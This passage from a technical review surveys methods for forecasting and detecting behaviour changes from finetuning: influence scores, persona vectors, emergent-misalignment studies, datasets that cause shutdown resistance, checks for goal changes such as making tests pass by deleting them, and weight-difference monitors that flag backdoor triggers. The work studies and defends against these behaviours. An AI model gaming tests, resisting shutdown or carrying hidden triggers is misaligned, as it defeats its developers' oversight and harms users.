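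| Step | Score for training example z | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Find the influence of z on the trait | −∇(v·a(x)) · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z) | Exact for a tiny change in weight, at a minimum of the loss |
| Set the Hessian H to the identity | −∇(v·a(x)) · ∇ℓ(z) | Assumption |
| Apply the chain rule to both gradients | −vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ g(z) | Exact |
| Write M for J(x) J(z)ᵀ | −vᵀ M g(z) | Definition |
| Set M to the identity | −v · g(z) | Assumption |
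| Replace −g(z) with a difference of activations | v · (a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)) | Assumption |

If H is set to the identity, the score measures the effect of the first step of training instead of the effect at the end. This score times the learning rate is the first-order change in v·a(x) after one plain gradient step on z.

The chain rule is exact if a(z) includes the activations at every token position, because the loss can depend on all of them. Parameters after the chosen layer drop out of the calculation because they have no effect on v·a(x).

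M is the tangent kernel again, but for the activations at one layer instead of the network's outputs. It describes how a training step that pushes the activations on z in one direction would move the activations on x. Setting M to the identity removes x from the formula, so each training example gets the same score whatever prompt the developer plans to test.

The last replacement is the hardest to justify. The vector −g(z) says how the activations should move to make the training answer more likely. Kowal and colleagues replace it with the difference between the activations on the training answer and those on the answer the model would have given. The final layer shows why this might work. If we ignore normalisation, the score for each possible next token is the inner product of the activations with a list of weights u for that token. The gradient is then

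−g = u(correct token) − average of u over the model's predictions.

This also compares the training answer with the model's own answer. But u contains the weights that produce a token, while the persona-vector score uses activations from a model reading the answer. The replacement works only if the two kinds of difference agree along v.

Kowal and colleagues' published derivation has two sign errors that cancel. They drop the minus sign when they move from the ordinary influence function to the version for concepts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* and *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) both keep it in their formulas for a training step. Later, Kowal and colleagues treat v·g(z) as proportional to the activation difference, although −v·g(z) should be the proportional quantity. The final score therefore has the right sign, and a high value means that training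 should strengthen the trait. But anyone who used the intermediate formula as printed, v·g(z), would rank the training examples in reverse.

Kowal and colleagues also discuss a score that takes less compute, which leaves out the model's own answer and uses only v·a(training answer). They point out that it gives high scores to examples that resemble what the model already writes, even though those examples would teach it little.

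### What the activation score leaves out

The persona-vector score is a gradient score without the kernel. It can still rank the examples correctly if M is the identity multiplied by the same positive number for every example, but it should fail when M is far from that form.

In a single linear layer where only W is trained, M is (h·h′) times the identity. Suppose two training examples have the same g, but h·h′ is 10 for one and 0.1 for the other. A step on the first moves the trait 100 times as far, although −v·g is the same for both. If h·h′ is negative, −v·g has the wrong sign. In deeper networks, M can also stretch some directions much more than others.

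Networks A and B, which have identical activations but learn differently, show what each simplification loses. The table lists the changes at the test input (0, 1), divided by the learning rate, after the same training step as before, on (1, 1) with a correct output of 2.

| Quantity observed | True change in A | True change in B | −v·g in A | −v·g in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output f | 0 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
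| Hidden activation h2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The score without the kernel is the same for both networks at the output, and it is wrong for both. It is right for both at the hidden layer because g includes v2, the weight that distinguishes them, but it fails there on the test input (0, −1), where h2 in B falls by 5 instead of rising.

In general, g carries information about the layers after the chosen one, and M about the layers up to it. Replacing g with recorded activations also removes the information about the later layers, so A and B get the same score.

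Measuring a trait at one layer can also miss learning in later layers. In network C, which stores t in h2 but multiplies it by zero, the training step leaves h2 unchanged at (0, 1) while the output rises by 25 times the learning rate. An influence score for h2 would correctly be zero, but a developer could wrongly conclude from it that the behaviour would stay the same.

In their theory of how finetuning weakens earlier safety training, Huang and colleagues also consider an identity kernel. With this kernel, the effect of the new data depends only on how much its next tokens overlap with those that distinguish aligned answers from misaligned ones. Their full formula instead uses a kernel that gives more weight to training examples that the model processes similarly to the test prompt. Without this weighting, the formula can't predict whether the data will make a model malicious everywhere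 or only after a trigger.

Methods that leave out the kernel can still work well. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) represents each example by its activations at the end of the prompt and the gradient with respect to the activations at the start of the answer. It then ranks training examples by their similarity to a harmful test case. For three finetuned models, 97% to 99% of the top 250 examples were harmful ones that the researchers had planted, compared with at most 29% for the best method based on parameter gradients. But the other training data were ordinary instructions, so a method could succeed by recognising similar texts, without estimating how much each example had changed the model.

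Kowal and colleagues' experiments fit the concern about the kernel, since the activation scores became less reliable when the finetuning data were far from the trait's usual subject matter. A developer could check for this before a training run by calculating both −vᵀMg and the activation score for a few hundred examples. This doesn't require computing the full matrix M, because −vᵀMg is the negative inner product of two parameter gradients. If the two scores rank the examples differently, the activation score, which takes less compute, is probably unreliable for the rest of the dataset.

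## Predicting what finetuning will do

Before finetuning a model on a new dataset, a developer would like to know which behaviours will change, in which direction and how far. If 5% of the model's answers to certain questions are harmful now, the ideal forecast would give the percentage after finetuning, such as 30%. A forecast that the rate will rise is weaker but still useful, and so is a ranking of the training examples by how much harm they will do. The developer could also finetune a copy of the model and test it, which for a small dataset can take less than an hour on one processor. Forecasts are therefore most valuable when training takes a lot of compute, or when they identify a behaviour nobody would have thought to test.

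Such surprises happen in practice. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The dataset made the model more dishonest, which was discovered only after deployment.

### Emergent misalignment

Most tests of these forecasts use emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered by accident in 2025. They finetuned a safety-trained model on code with security flaws, and it gave harmful answers to unrelated messages, even "I am bored". *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect did not appear when the model was told that the insecure code was for teaching. Other researchers have since produced the effect in several model families with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow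 datasets. Harmless versions of the same data don't have a comparable effect, so additional training alone is not the cause.

Researchers usually measure the effect by asking the finetuned model a set of open questions and having another language model score the answers for harm. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the misalignment rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, or when the threshold for calling an answer harmful changes. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but most of the apparent improvement came from a difference in the length of the answers in the training data.

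Even the format of the data affects what finetuning does. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, changed the format of several datasets but not their content, for example by turning bad medical advice into computer code. This lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average, so a forecast based only on how harmful the content is will often be wrong.

### Forecasts from persona vectors

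Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. They built an "evil" vector from the difference between a model's activations with an evil system prompt and with a kind one. They forecast a dataset's effect by averaging the activation score derived earlier, v · (a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)), which they call the projection difference, over its examples. A high average means that training should make the model more evil.

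When the training answers are random samples from the model itself, the average projection difference is zero. This is as it should be, because the gradient is also zero on average, so one small step should change little. A score that leaves out the model's own answer need not average to zero in this case.

However, the derivation from influence functions showed that the score does not depend on the test prompt. Li and colleagues studied almost exactly this missing dependence. They recorded the original model's activations at the end of each training prompt and averaged them. They then measured the distance between this average and each test prompt's activations, defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity. The test prompts were 822 real requests to chatbots that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. After finetuning, the models gave the most harmful answers to the prompts closest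 to the training data. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before finetuning.

This is strong evidence that emergent misalignment spreads unevenly and that the original model's activations help predict where. The exact figure probably overstates their predictive power somewhat. Li and colleagues reported the best layer for each combination, though many other layers also worked, and they averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which reduces noise. In three of the four datasets, the closest prompts were also the most open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

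A bigger limitation is that the distance depends only on the prompts. The distances would not change if the training data answered the same medical questions correctly. So the method can predict where an effect will spread, but not whether there will be an effect.

The two scores complement each other. In a single linear layer, a training example's effect on a trait is proportional to the gradient score −v·g multiplied by h·h′, where h and h′ are the incoming activations for the training example and the test prompt. The projection difference can replace −v·g, and the similarity between prompts can replace h·h′. A natural next step would be to test their product, which would depend on both the training answers and the test prompt and would need no gradients.

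Li and colleagues also argue against the popular explanation that finetuning switches on a general evil persona. When they gave models an evil system prompt instead of finetuning them, the harm did not depend on distance. They also compared the directions in activation space that separate misaligned models from aligned behaviour. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the directions from models trained on medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. These directions came from finetuned models, not system prompts, so the experiment does not test persona vectors directly. But it suggests that a developer who screens data with a single "misalignment" vector could miss some kinds of misalignment.

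Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, predicted how harmful a finetuned model's answers to individual questions would be. Their predictor took as input only the questions' activations in the models before the narrow finetuning, and it explained 20–50% of the variance. However, they fitted it to the finetuned models' scores on other questions, so a developer would need to complete a training run before using it. This makes the result more useful as evidence about where the information lies than as a practical forecast.

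### Finding behaviours nobody chose to look for

A persona vector requires someone to name the trait first. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to find the traits in the data instead. They study preference data, which pairs each prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. They run a sparse autoencoder on both answers and use statistical tests to find the features that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. For instance, if a feature for flattery is much more common in the preferred answers, a model trained on this data may learn to flatter.

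On Dolci, a widely used public preference dataset, this approach flagged sycophancy and weaker safeguards. Models trained on the data were easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety training) than they had been before this stage. A developer who sees such a warning knows what to test, but not how large the change will be. A feature that distinguishes the answers is also only a candidate for what the model will learn. The reward depends on all the features together, and two features that always occur together would look equally important even if the model learned only one.

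### Data2Behavior: forecasting a rate

Wang and colleagues attempted the harder task of forecasting rates in *From Data to Behavior*, published in February 2026. They call the task Data2Behavior. Their method runs the original model on the training examples, takes the activations h at the last token of each one, and averages them. It then adds this average to the activations a on each test prompt, in every layer:

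a′ = a + α·(average of h)

The coefficient α sets the strength of the steering. The researchers sample answers from the altered model and count how often the behaviour appears. They train nothing, so the forecast is a form of steering with a vector derived from the dataset.

The main test used data for subliminal learning. Wang and colleagues built four datasets to make a model favour a particular target, then removed anything that seemed related to it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favourite.

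| Target | Before finetuning | Forecast | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

All four forecasts are increases of 7 to 13 percentage points, while the true changes ranged from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 89. The method seems to predict a moderate increase whatever the data, and it was about right for pandas and the UK, where the effects happened to be moderate.

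The New York result is partly excusable. Finetuning on a control dataset without the bias also lowered the rate, to 0.8%, so most of the fall had nothing to do with the hidden preference, though a developer would still want to know about it.

The choice of α is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and used the best result as the forecast. If "best" means closest to the finetuned model, they needed the finetuned model's result to make the forecast. If it means highest, the forecast could never be a decrease, because α = 0 gives the original rate. Large values also make the model produce repetitive nonsense. In one test with 32 training examples, this began at α = 3, where the rate for Reagan was 3.2%, compared with 18.8% at α = 1 and 21.4% at α = 2. This may be why the method couldn't get close to 98%.

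Wang and colleagues also forecast how often the model would comply with harmful requests after finetuning on harmless instructions or on code. The rate started at 40.75%, and they correctly forecast an increase in all four cases. But for one dataset, subtracting the average activations had almost the same effect as adding them, raising the rate to 48.0% at α = −2 and 47.25% at α = 2. If the activations carried a real signal about the data, subtracting them should have had the opposite effect, so the intervention may simply have disturbed the model's safety training. Results for another dataset were closer to what was expected, with rates of 40.35% at α = −2 and 52.1% at α = 2.

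The average of h, like a projection computed without the model's own answers, does not measure how the training data differ from what the model would have written. It can therefore predict a change even when the data would teach the model nothing.

Forecasting takes less time than finetuning, but the savings are modest. A forecast for Qwen3-14B took about 450 seconds on one processor, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 seconds for finetuning. For Gemma 3 12B, it took about 700 seconds, compared with 5,600 to 7,400. At this scale, most developers would be better off finetuning the model and measuring the result.

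### Filtering the data and retraining

Rankings of training examples are easier to test. Researchers remove the highest-ranked examples, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour becomes less common. They can also remove the lowest-ranked examples, which should make the behaviour more common.

Kowal and colleagues did this with four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and mathematics problems with mistakes in the answers. Half of each dataset was harmless. They compared four methods: ordinary influence functions, the projection difference, a simpler filter that leaves out the model's own answer, and Concept Influence, which measures an example's influence on a persona vector. Because Concept Influence uses a vector as the query, its result isn't tied to the wording of one answer.

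Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The activation scores beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the harmful examples resemble the "evil" trait. On the mathematics problems, which don't resemble that trait, the simple filter sometimes failed completely and the projection difference was less reliable than the gradient methods.

Training on only the 10–20% of examples with the highest scores sometimes produced a more evil model than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the model trained on the full dataset had an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while one trained on a selected subset scored roughly ten times as high.

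The activation scores take much less computation than the gradient scores. For 1,000 examples, the simple filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142 seconds and Concept Influence 1,170 seconds, about 20 times as long as the filter. The Concept Influence figure excludes approximating the inverse Hessian. The activation scores also needed only the original model, whereas Kowal and colleagues calculated the gradient scores from a model that had already been finetuned, so the most accurate method in this comparison was not strictly a forecast.

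On real data, the simplest method did best. Kowal and colleagues finetuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, about 2–3% of them toxic. Finetuning on all the data raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. When they kept only the 5% of examples that the simple filter rated safest, the model still scored 67 on instructions, with an evil score of 0.8. Toxic conversations are probably easy to recognise from activations, so a method can remove them without modelling the training process. The differences in evil score were also small on a scale of 0 to 100.

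### When every example is bad

If half of a dataset is harmless, a method can succeed just by separating good examples from bad ones. Paulo and colleagues removed this shortcut by using datasets that contained only wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers or education, with 5,900 examples in each. They finetuned OLMo 3 7B, sampled answers to 44 questions and used them to calculate each training example's influence on misalignment. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model with 12 random seeds. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a separate model that classifies text as harmful or safe.

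| Career advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| 20% least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Influence contains information that a judgement of harmfulness does not. When Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples into ten equal groups by influence and trained a model on each, misalignment generally rose with influence, including across the middle groups. The misalignment rate was about 20 points higher for the most influential group than for a random group of the same size, and about 20 points lower for the least influential group. The cosine similarity between gradients, which doesn't require the Hessian, worked almost as well.

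Another experiment used an equal mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and much better than influence did, but filtering by its scores worked no better than filtering by influence. A method that is good at finding bad examples may not be good at finding the ones that change the model most.

The rankings did not transfer well between models. Removing the examples most influential for OLMo worked better than removing those most influential for a Qwen or Llama model. For advice about cars, the rank correlations between different models were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for careers and education some were negative. The correlations between two training runs of the same model were 0.75 to 0.85. This supports the view that an example's effect depends on the model's parameters as well as on the text, and it means a developer can't safely calculate influence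 once and reuse it for every model.

Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some bad advice is more influential. They had a language model rate the examples on how wrong, harmful, subtle and confident they were, and on how vulnerable the user seemed. Influential examples tended to be more confident and more obviously wrong, but the correlation was only moderate, and selecting data by these ratings had less effect than selecting it by influence. Part of the explanation may be that some examples teach the finetuned model less overall. Training on only the least influential fifth of the data also lowered its rate of bad answers on the training topic, from about 95% to slightly below 80%.

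These scores are not forecasts either, because Paulo and colleagues calculated them from the answers of a model that was already misaligned. Their result is mainly useful for deciding what to remove before a second training run.

### A baseline without activations or gradients

Methods that look inside a network should do better than methods that look only at its behaviour. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, provide a demanding baseline of this kind. They finetuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one topic, with many different training settings. They then compared how often each model showed the behaviour on that topic and on others. The two rates lay close to a straight line after a probit transformation:

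Φ⁻¹(rate on another topic) ≈ α + β·Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Suppose α is −1 and β is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions should give them to 16% of home-repair questions. If the medical rate rises to 90%, the home-repair rate should rise to 36%.

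For each pair of topics, roughly the same line fitted all five models, including Falcon Mamba, which has a different architecture from the others. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by fitting the line to four models and using it to predict the fifth. The median R², the share of the variation that the line predicted, was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. The sycophancy result is less impressive because sycophancy spread almost completely, so a forecast that a model would be equally sycophantic on every topic would have been nearly correct. There were also exceptions for unsafe advice. After training on advice about extreme sports, OLMo 3 7B had a slope of 0.16 on medical questions, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66.

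The line can't predict anything from the data alone, because it requires the trained model's rate on the training topic. A developer might guess this rate, since long training on only bad advice usually makes it very high. But fitting the line also requires earlier models tested on both topics. By then the developer has already decided which topics matter, and could test the new model on them directly with little extra effort. This is also a milder test than the one with insecure code, because every topic involved giving advice.

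The line is mainly useful for showing which training choices help. Changing the learning rate, the amount of training or the weight decay mostly moved a model along the same line, so these changes made it less unsafe on other topics mainly by making it learn less on the training topic. Mukherjee and colleagues lowered the slope by training only the last three layers. When a model was trained on medical questions and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.37 with the last three layers and 0.63 with the first three. If both versions started out giving unsafe advice on 50% of medical questions and 16% of home-repair questions, raising the medical rate to 98% would raise the home-repair rate to about 40% in the first case and 60% in the second. The slope was lower for the last layers in all ten pairs of topics for unsafe advice, but not for sycophancy.

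This result shows a limitation of forecasts from activations. The projection difference depends only on the original model and the data, so it is the same whichever layers the developer plans to train. If training changes only the last three layers, a middle layer's activations on a fixed text will not shift along a persona vector, as in network C, even if the model has learned to give unsafe advice. The tangent kernel does depend on which layers are trained, because it sums the contributions of the parameters that training can change.

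Mukherjee and colleagues tried to reproduce the pattern with steering. They built vectors from a finetuned model's activations on safe and unsafe answers, then added them to the original model one layer at a time. Steering produced the most unsafe answers in the middle layers. The slopes from steering were noisy and showed no consistent trend from early to late layers, whereas those from finetuning fell almost steadily. How well a vector produces a behaviour at a given layer therefore poorly predicts how far the behaviour will spread when training changes that layer.

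### Why training finds the broad solution

A model could fit a dataset of bad medical advice by learning to give bad advice only about medicine, but it usually learns to behave badly more generally. *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, by Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), explains why in terms of the parameters. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the general solution is easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if it fits the data with a small change to the weights, and stable if small disturbances to the weights worsen the fit only slightly.

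A model with two weights illustrates the argument about efficiency. Let the output f measure how bad the advice is:

f = 3a + b·m

where m is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others. The weight a controls bad advice in general and b controls bad medical advice. Both start at zero, and the training data contain only medical questions with a target of 1.

| Solution | a | b | f on medical questions | f on other questions | a² + b² |
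|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by gradient descent | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Narrow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both solutions fit the data perfectly, but the narrow one needs a weight change with ten times the squared length. Gradient descent moves a three times as fast as b, because a has three times the effect on the output, so 90% of the bad advice spreads to other questions. The same figure can be calculated from the tangent kernel before training, since the kernel is 10 between two medical questions and 9 between a medical question and a non-medical one.

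The narrow solution still exists. According to Paulo and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues could reach it by adding a KL divergence penalty, which discourages the model from changing its predictions elsewhere. In the example, a penalty on any change in f for other questions would hold a at zero, so the model could fit the finetuning data only through b.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution without such a penalty by finetuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning rate schedules. Runs that fitted the data equally well were about equally aligned. This agrees with the finding that ordinary training settings only move models along the probit line.

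The two-weight example assumes that the general weight has a stronger effect, but in a real model this is what most needs explaining. Efficiency and stability describe the broad solution's advantage without fully explaining its source, but they do suggest a way to predict whether a behaviour will spread. Before training, a developer could calculate the kernel between examples in the dataset and prompts on other subjects. If it is nearly as large as the kernel within the dataset, the behaviour will probably spread. Changes in the kernel over a long run could make this prediction wrong, but the prediction would at least account for which layers the developer plans to train.

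### Asking a language model to read the data

A developer can also give the dataset to a strong language model and ask what training on it will do. Ye and colleagues tested this on datasets designed to make this difficult. They used automated searches to find 6,575 small datasets, typically about 150 examples each, that look like ordinary training data but cause one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. One dataset they show for acting distressed consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

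They then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to choose the behaviour that each of 64 datasets would cause. The researchers who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials. Random guesses would have been right in 50%, because many datasets cause several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86%.

Resisting shutdown was a correct answer for 67% of the datasets, so giving that answer every time would have scored slightly higher than the researchers did. GPT-5.6 Sol also usually gave that answer when it failed to choose the intended behaviour. If only the intended behaviour counts as correct, the researchers were right in 21% of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guesses. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved this without access to the activations or weights of the model that would be trained.

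This works partly because many side effects do not depend strongly on the model. Ye and colleagues searched with a Qwen model of 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the datasets also caused the behaviour in all five of the other models. Among the datasets whose effects every automated reader had failed to predict, only 53% caused it in all five. The effects that are hardest to predict from the text therefore depend most on the model, and gradients and activations have the best chance of improving predictions for them.

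The accuracy of any forecast is also limited. Some of the datasets did not cause the behaviour when Ye and colleagues repeated the finetuning. A forecast for such a dataset would have to be a probability, and a single training run can't show whether the probability was right.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it needs | What it predicts | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection difference | Original model, persona vector | Which examples strengthen a chosen trait | 142 seconds per 1,000 examples | Unreliable when the data are far from the trait's subject |
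| Distance between prompts | Original model, training and test prompts | Where misalignment will spread | One pass over the prompts | Ignores the training answers |
| Autoencoder features of preference data | Original data, sparse autoencoder | Behaviours worth testing | One pass over the answers | Gives no size |
| Data2Behavior | Original model, test prompts, choice of α | Rate after finetuning | About 10–27% of the time for finetuning | Wrong size, and sometimes wrong direction |
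| Influence functions and Concept Influence | Finetuned model, gradients, approximate Hessian | Which examples to remove | About 1,160 seconds per 1,000 examples, plus the Hessian | Needs a training run first |
| Probit line | Trained model's rate on one topic, earlier models tested on both | Rate on another topic | A training run and a test | Some models have different slopes |
| Reading by a language model | The data and a list of behaviours | Which behaviour will appear | One reading of the data | Misses the intended behaviour in 43% of trials |

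The figures come from different models, datasets and measures, so they don't show which method is best. The collection of 6,575 datasets would allow a direct comparison, but every dataset in it raises its target behaviour, so a method that always predicted an increase would get a perfect score for direction. A fair test would also include harmless datasets on the same subjects, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* does for emergent misalignment. It would fix every setting, including α and the choice of layer, before anyone trained the models.

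## Detecting a change of goal during training

Because forecasts of finetuning are unreliable, a developer also needs to check the model while it trains. A change of goal, meaning a lasting shift in the outcomes its behaviour favours across contexts, is especially hard to notice. Suppose a developer trains a model on programming problems and rewards it when its code passes automated tests. Several kinds of change could follow:

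| Change | On programming problems | On other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New skill | Solves harder problems | Pursues the same outcomes as before |
| New style | Writes longer comments | Writes longer answers with the same content |
| Triggered behaviour | Deletes failing tests if the prompt contains a certain phrase | Behaves as before unless the phrase appears |
| Goal change | Makes the tests pass even if the code doesn't work | Seeks high scores at the user's expense |

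A developer can tell a habit from a goal by blocking the model's usual route to the outcome. Once the model can't edit the tests, it should go back to writing code if it only had a habit of deleting them. If it favours passing the tests by any means, it should look for another way, such as writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

Behavioural tests like this need many prompts and can still miss a change of goal. Evidence from inside the network could help, but none of the methods below measures goals directly. Each relies on a proxy:

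| Method | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Persona vectors at successive checkpoints | Activations along a direction for one named trait |
| Activation differences | The average shift in activations on unrelated text |
| Spectra of weight differences | The directions in which the weights changed most |
| Weight arithmetic | Similarity to the weight change of a deliberately misaligned model |
| Loss along chosen directions | Which examples the model learns together |
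| Kernel overlap | How closely kernel eigenvectors match a known feature |

### Following a trait through training

Persona vectors are the most direct of these proxies if the developer can guess which trait a new goal would involve. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for four traits at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. A model at this stage can't follow instructions, so for the "evil" trait they described a character who was either cruel or harmless and let the model continue the text. They computed the vector from the two kinds of continuation, steered the model with it, and had another model score the resulting text.

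Persona vectors extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining worked. They may exist even earlier, but the model couldn't write coherently enough before then to extract them. The traits developed at different times. Steering towards evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, but steering towards humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

A model that predicts internet text has to predict what villains say, so it needs some way to represent them. An evil direction this early in pretraining is therefore not evidence of an evil goal. Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished chat model, which suggests that later training changes how the model uses these directions more than it creates them.

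In the later stages, the effect of the evil and sycophancy vectors fell mainly during training on preference data. The stage before that, finetuning on example answers, reduced only the effect of the impoliteness vector. It even seemed to strengthen the evil vector, though Moskvoretskii and colleagues think the vector only became easier to extract.

These experiments measure how much a model's behaviour changes when someone intervenes on it. To detect a goal change, a developer would want to measure the model without intervening, for example by averaging v·a over its ordinary answers at each checkpoint, where v is the persona vector and a the activations. But this could miss a goal that has no obvious personality trait, or one for which nobody has built a vector.

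### When the direction itself moves

The vector can also change between checkpoints. In OLMo 3 7B, the first usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones. Suppose the early vector is (0.3, 0.95), the late vector is (1, 0), and the average activations are (10, 0) at both checkpoints. A developer who extracts a new vector each time will see the score rise from 3 to 10, although the activations are the same. A developer who keeps the early vector will instead underestimate a shift along the late direction, because a shift of 1 raises the score by only 0.3.

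We can separate the two sources of change:

v₂·a₂ − v₁·a₁ = v₁·(a₂ − a₁) + (v₂ − v₁)·a₂

The first term on the right comes from the activations and the second from the vector. In the example, these terms are 0 and 7, so the whole increase comes from the vector.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the text behind the evil vector became more sadistic early in pretraining, while the text behind the sycophancy vector became less evasive about users' problematic views. An "evil" score at one checkpoint may therefore measure a somewhat different trait from the same score at another. The shift toward sadism also appeared in a second model, Apertus-8B, but the change in sycophancy did not.

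Vectors from neighbouring checkpoints were similar, so comparisons over short stretches of training are safer, but small rotations can add up. A cosine similarity of 0.95 is an angle of about 18 degrees, so five such rotations in the same direction would leave the last vector roughly at right angles to the first. Finetuning is much shorter than pretraining and probably rotates the vectors less. A developer can check this by extracting the vectors before and after finetuning and comparing them.

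### Comparing activations before and after

A developer who can't name the trait can start by comparing two models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 web texts through models before and after finetuning. They averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions.

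They then interpreted this average in two ways. They added it to the finetuned model's activations as the model generated text, and the output resembled the finetuning data. They also inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a word, and checked which words became likely. For a model finetuned on risky financial advice, the likely words included "stocks", "options" and "investments", even though the web texts had nothing to do with finance.

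To measure how useful the results were, researchers gave them to a GPT-5 agent, which had to work out what each of 33 models had been finetuned to do. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to each model and its original version. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
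| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts only | 39% | 1% |

This is a large advantage over prompting, but most of the models had not learned a new goal. Twenty of the 33 had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, and only six were emergently misaligned. For those six, an agent could get a grade of 2 by recognising the bad advice or just by naming its topic. A model trained on good medical advice might show much the same medical traces. The agent reliably noticed the misaligned data or odd behaviour in three of the six when it used only activation differences.

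The task was also easier because the training data was narrow. If every example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards baking on all inputs. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by restoring the original activations along the direction of the average difference. The loss went up on the finetuning data, and in two of three models it went down on unrelated text, as we would expect if the shift were overfitting.

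Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind. When the researchers mixed the finetuning data with an equal amount of web text, no agent's average grade exceeded 2. Even a tenth as much web text weakened the traces substantially, though in one model it also weakened the false beliefs. Developers usually train on varied data, so this method would probably work much worse on a real training run than on these test models.

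### Comparing weights

Averaging activations over ordinary text also misses any change that ordinary text does not activate. Suppose a linear layer has two inputs, and the second is nonzero only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. Finetuning adds a weight of 2 from this input to the first output. Ordinary text gives the input (1, 0), so finetuning doesn't change the layer's output. A prompt with the phrase gives (1, 1), and the output shifts by (2, 0). No amount of ordinary text would reveal this change, but subtracting the old weights from the new ones would.

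Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, turn this idea into a monitor. They use singular value decomposition to write the weight difference as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

with the largest σ first. Each u is a direction in the layer's output, and σ measures how strongly finetuning changed the weights that write to it. In the example there is only one term, with σ = 2, u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1).

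The monitor takes the first 20 output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. As the model processes ordinary text, the monitor records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It flags any input whose similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range, then widens the range to include the new value.

The false alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more text. If all n inputs so far come from the same distribution, the newest has about a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs. The actual rate is probably lower, because one unusual input can set records along many directions at once.

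In nine tests on models with backdoors (secret phrases that switch off safety training), the monitor flagged 93–100% of uses of the backdoor, with a false alarm rate below 1%. For one of these models, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried principal component analysis on the activations. It separated prompts containing the secret phrase from other prompts when the data included 313 of them, but failed when it included only 10. The monitor needed no examples of prompts with the phrase in advance.

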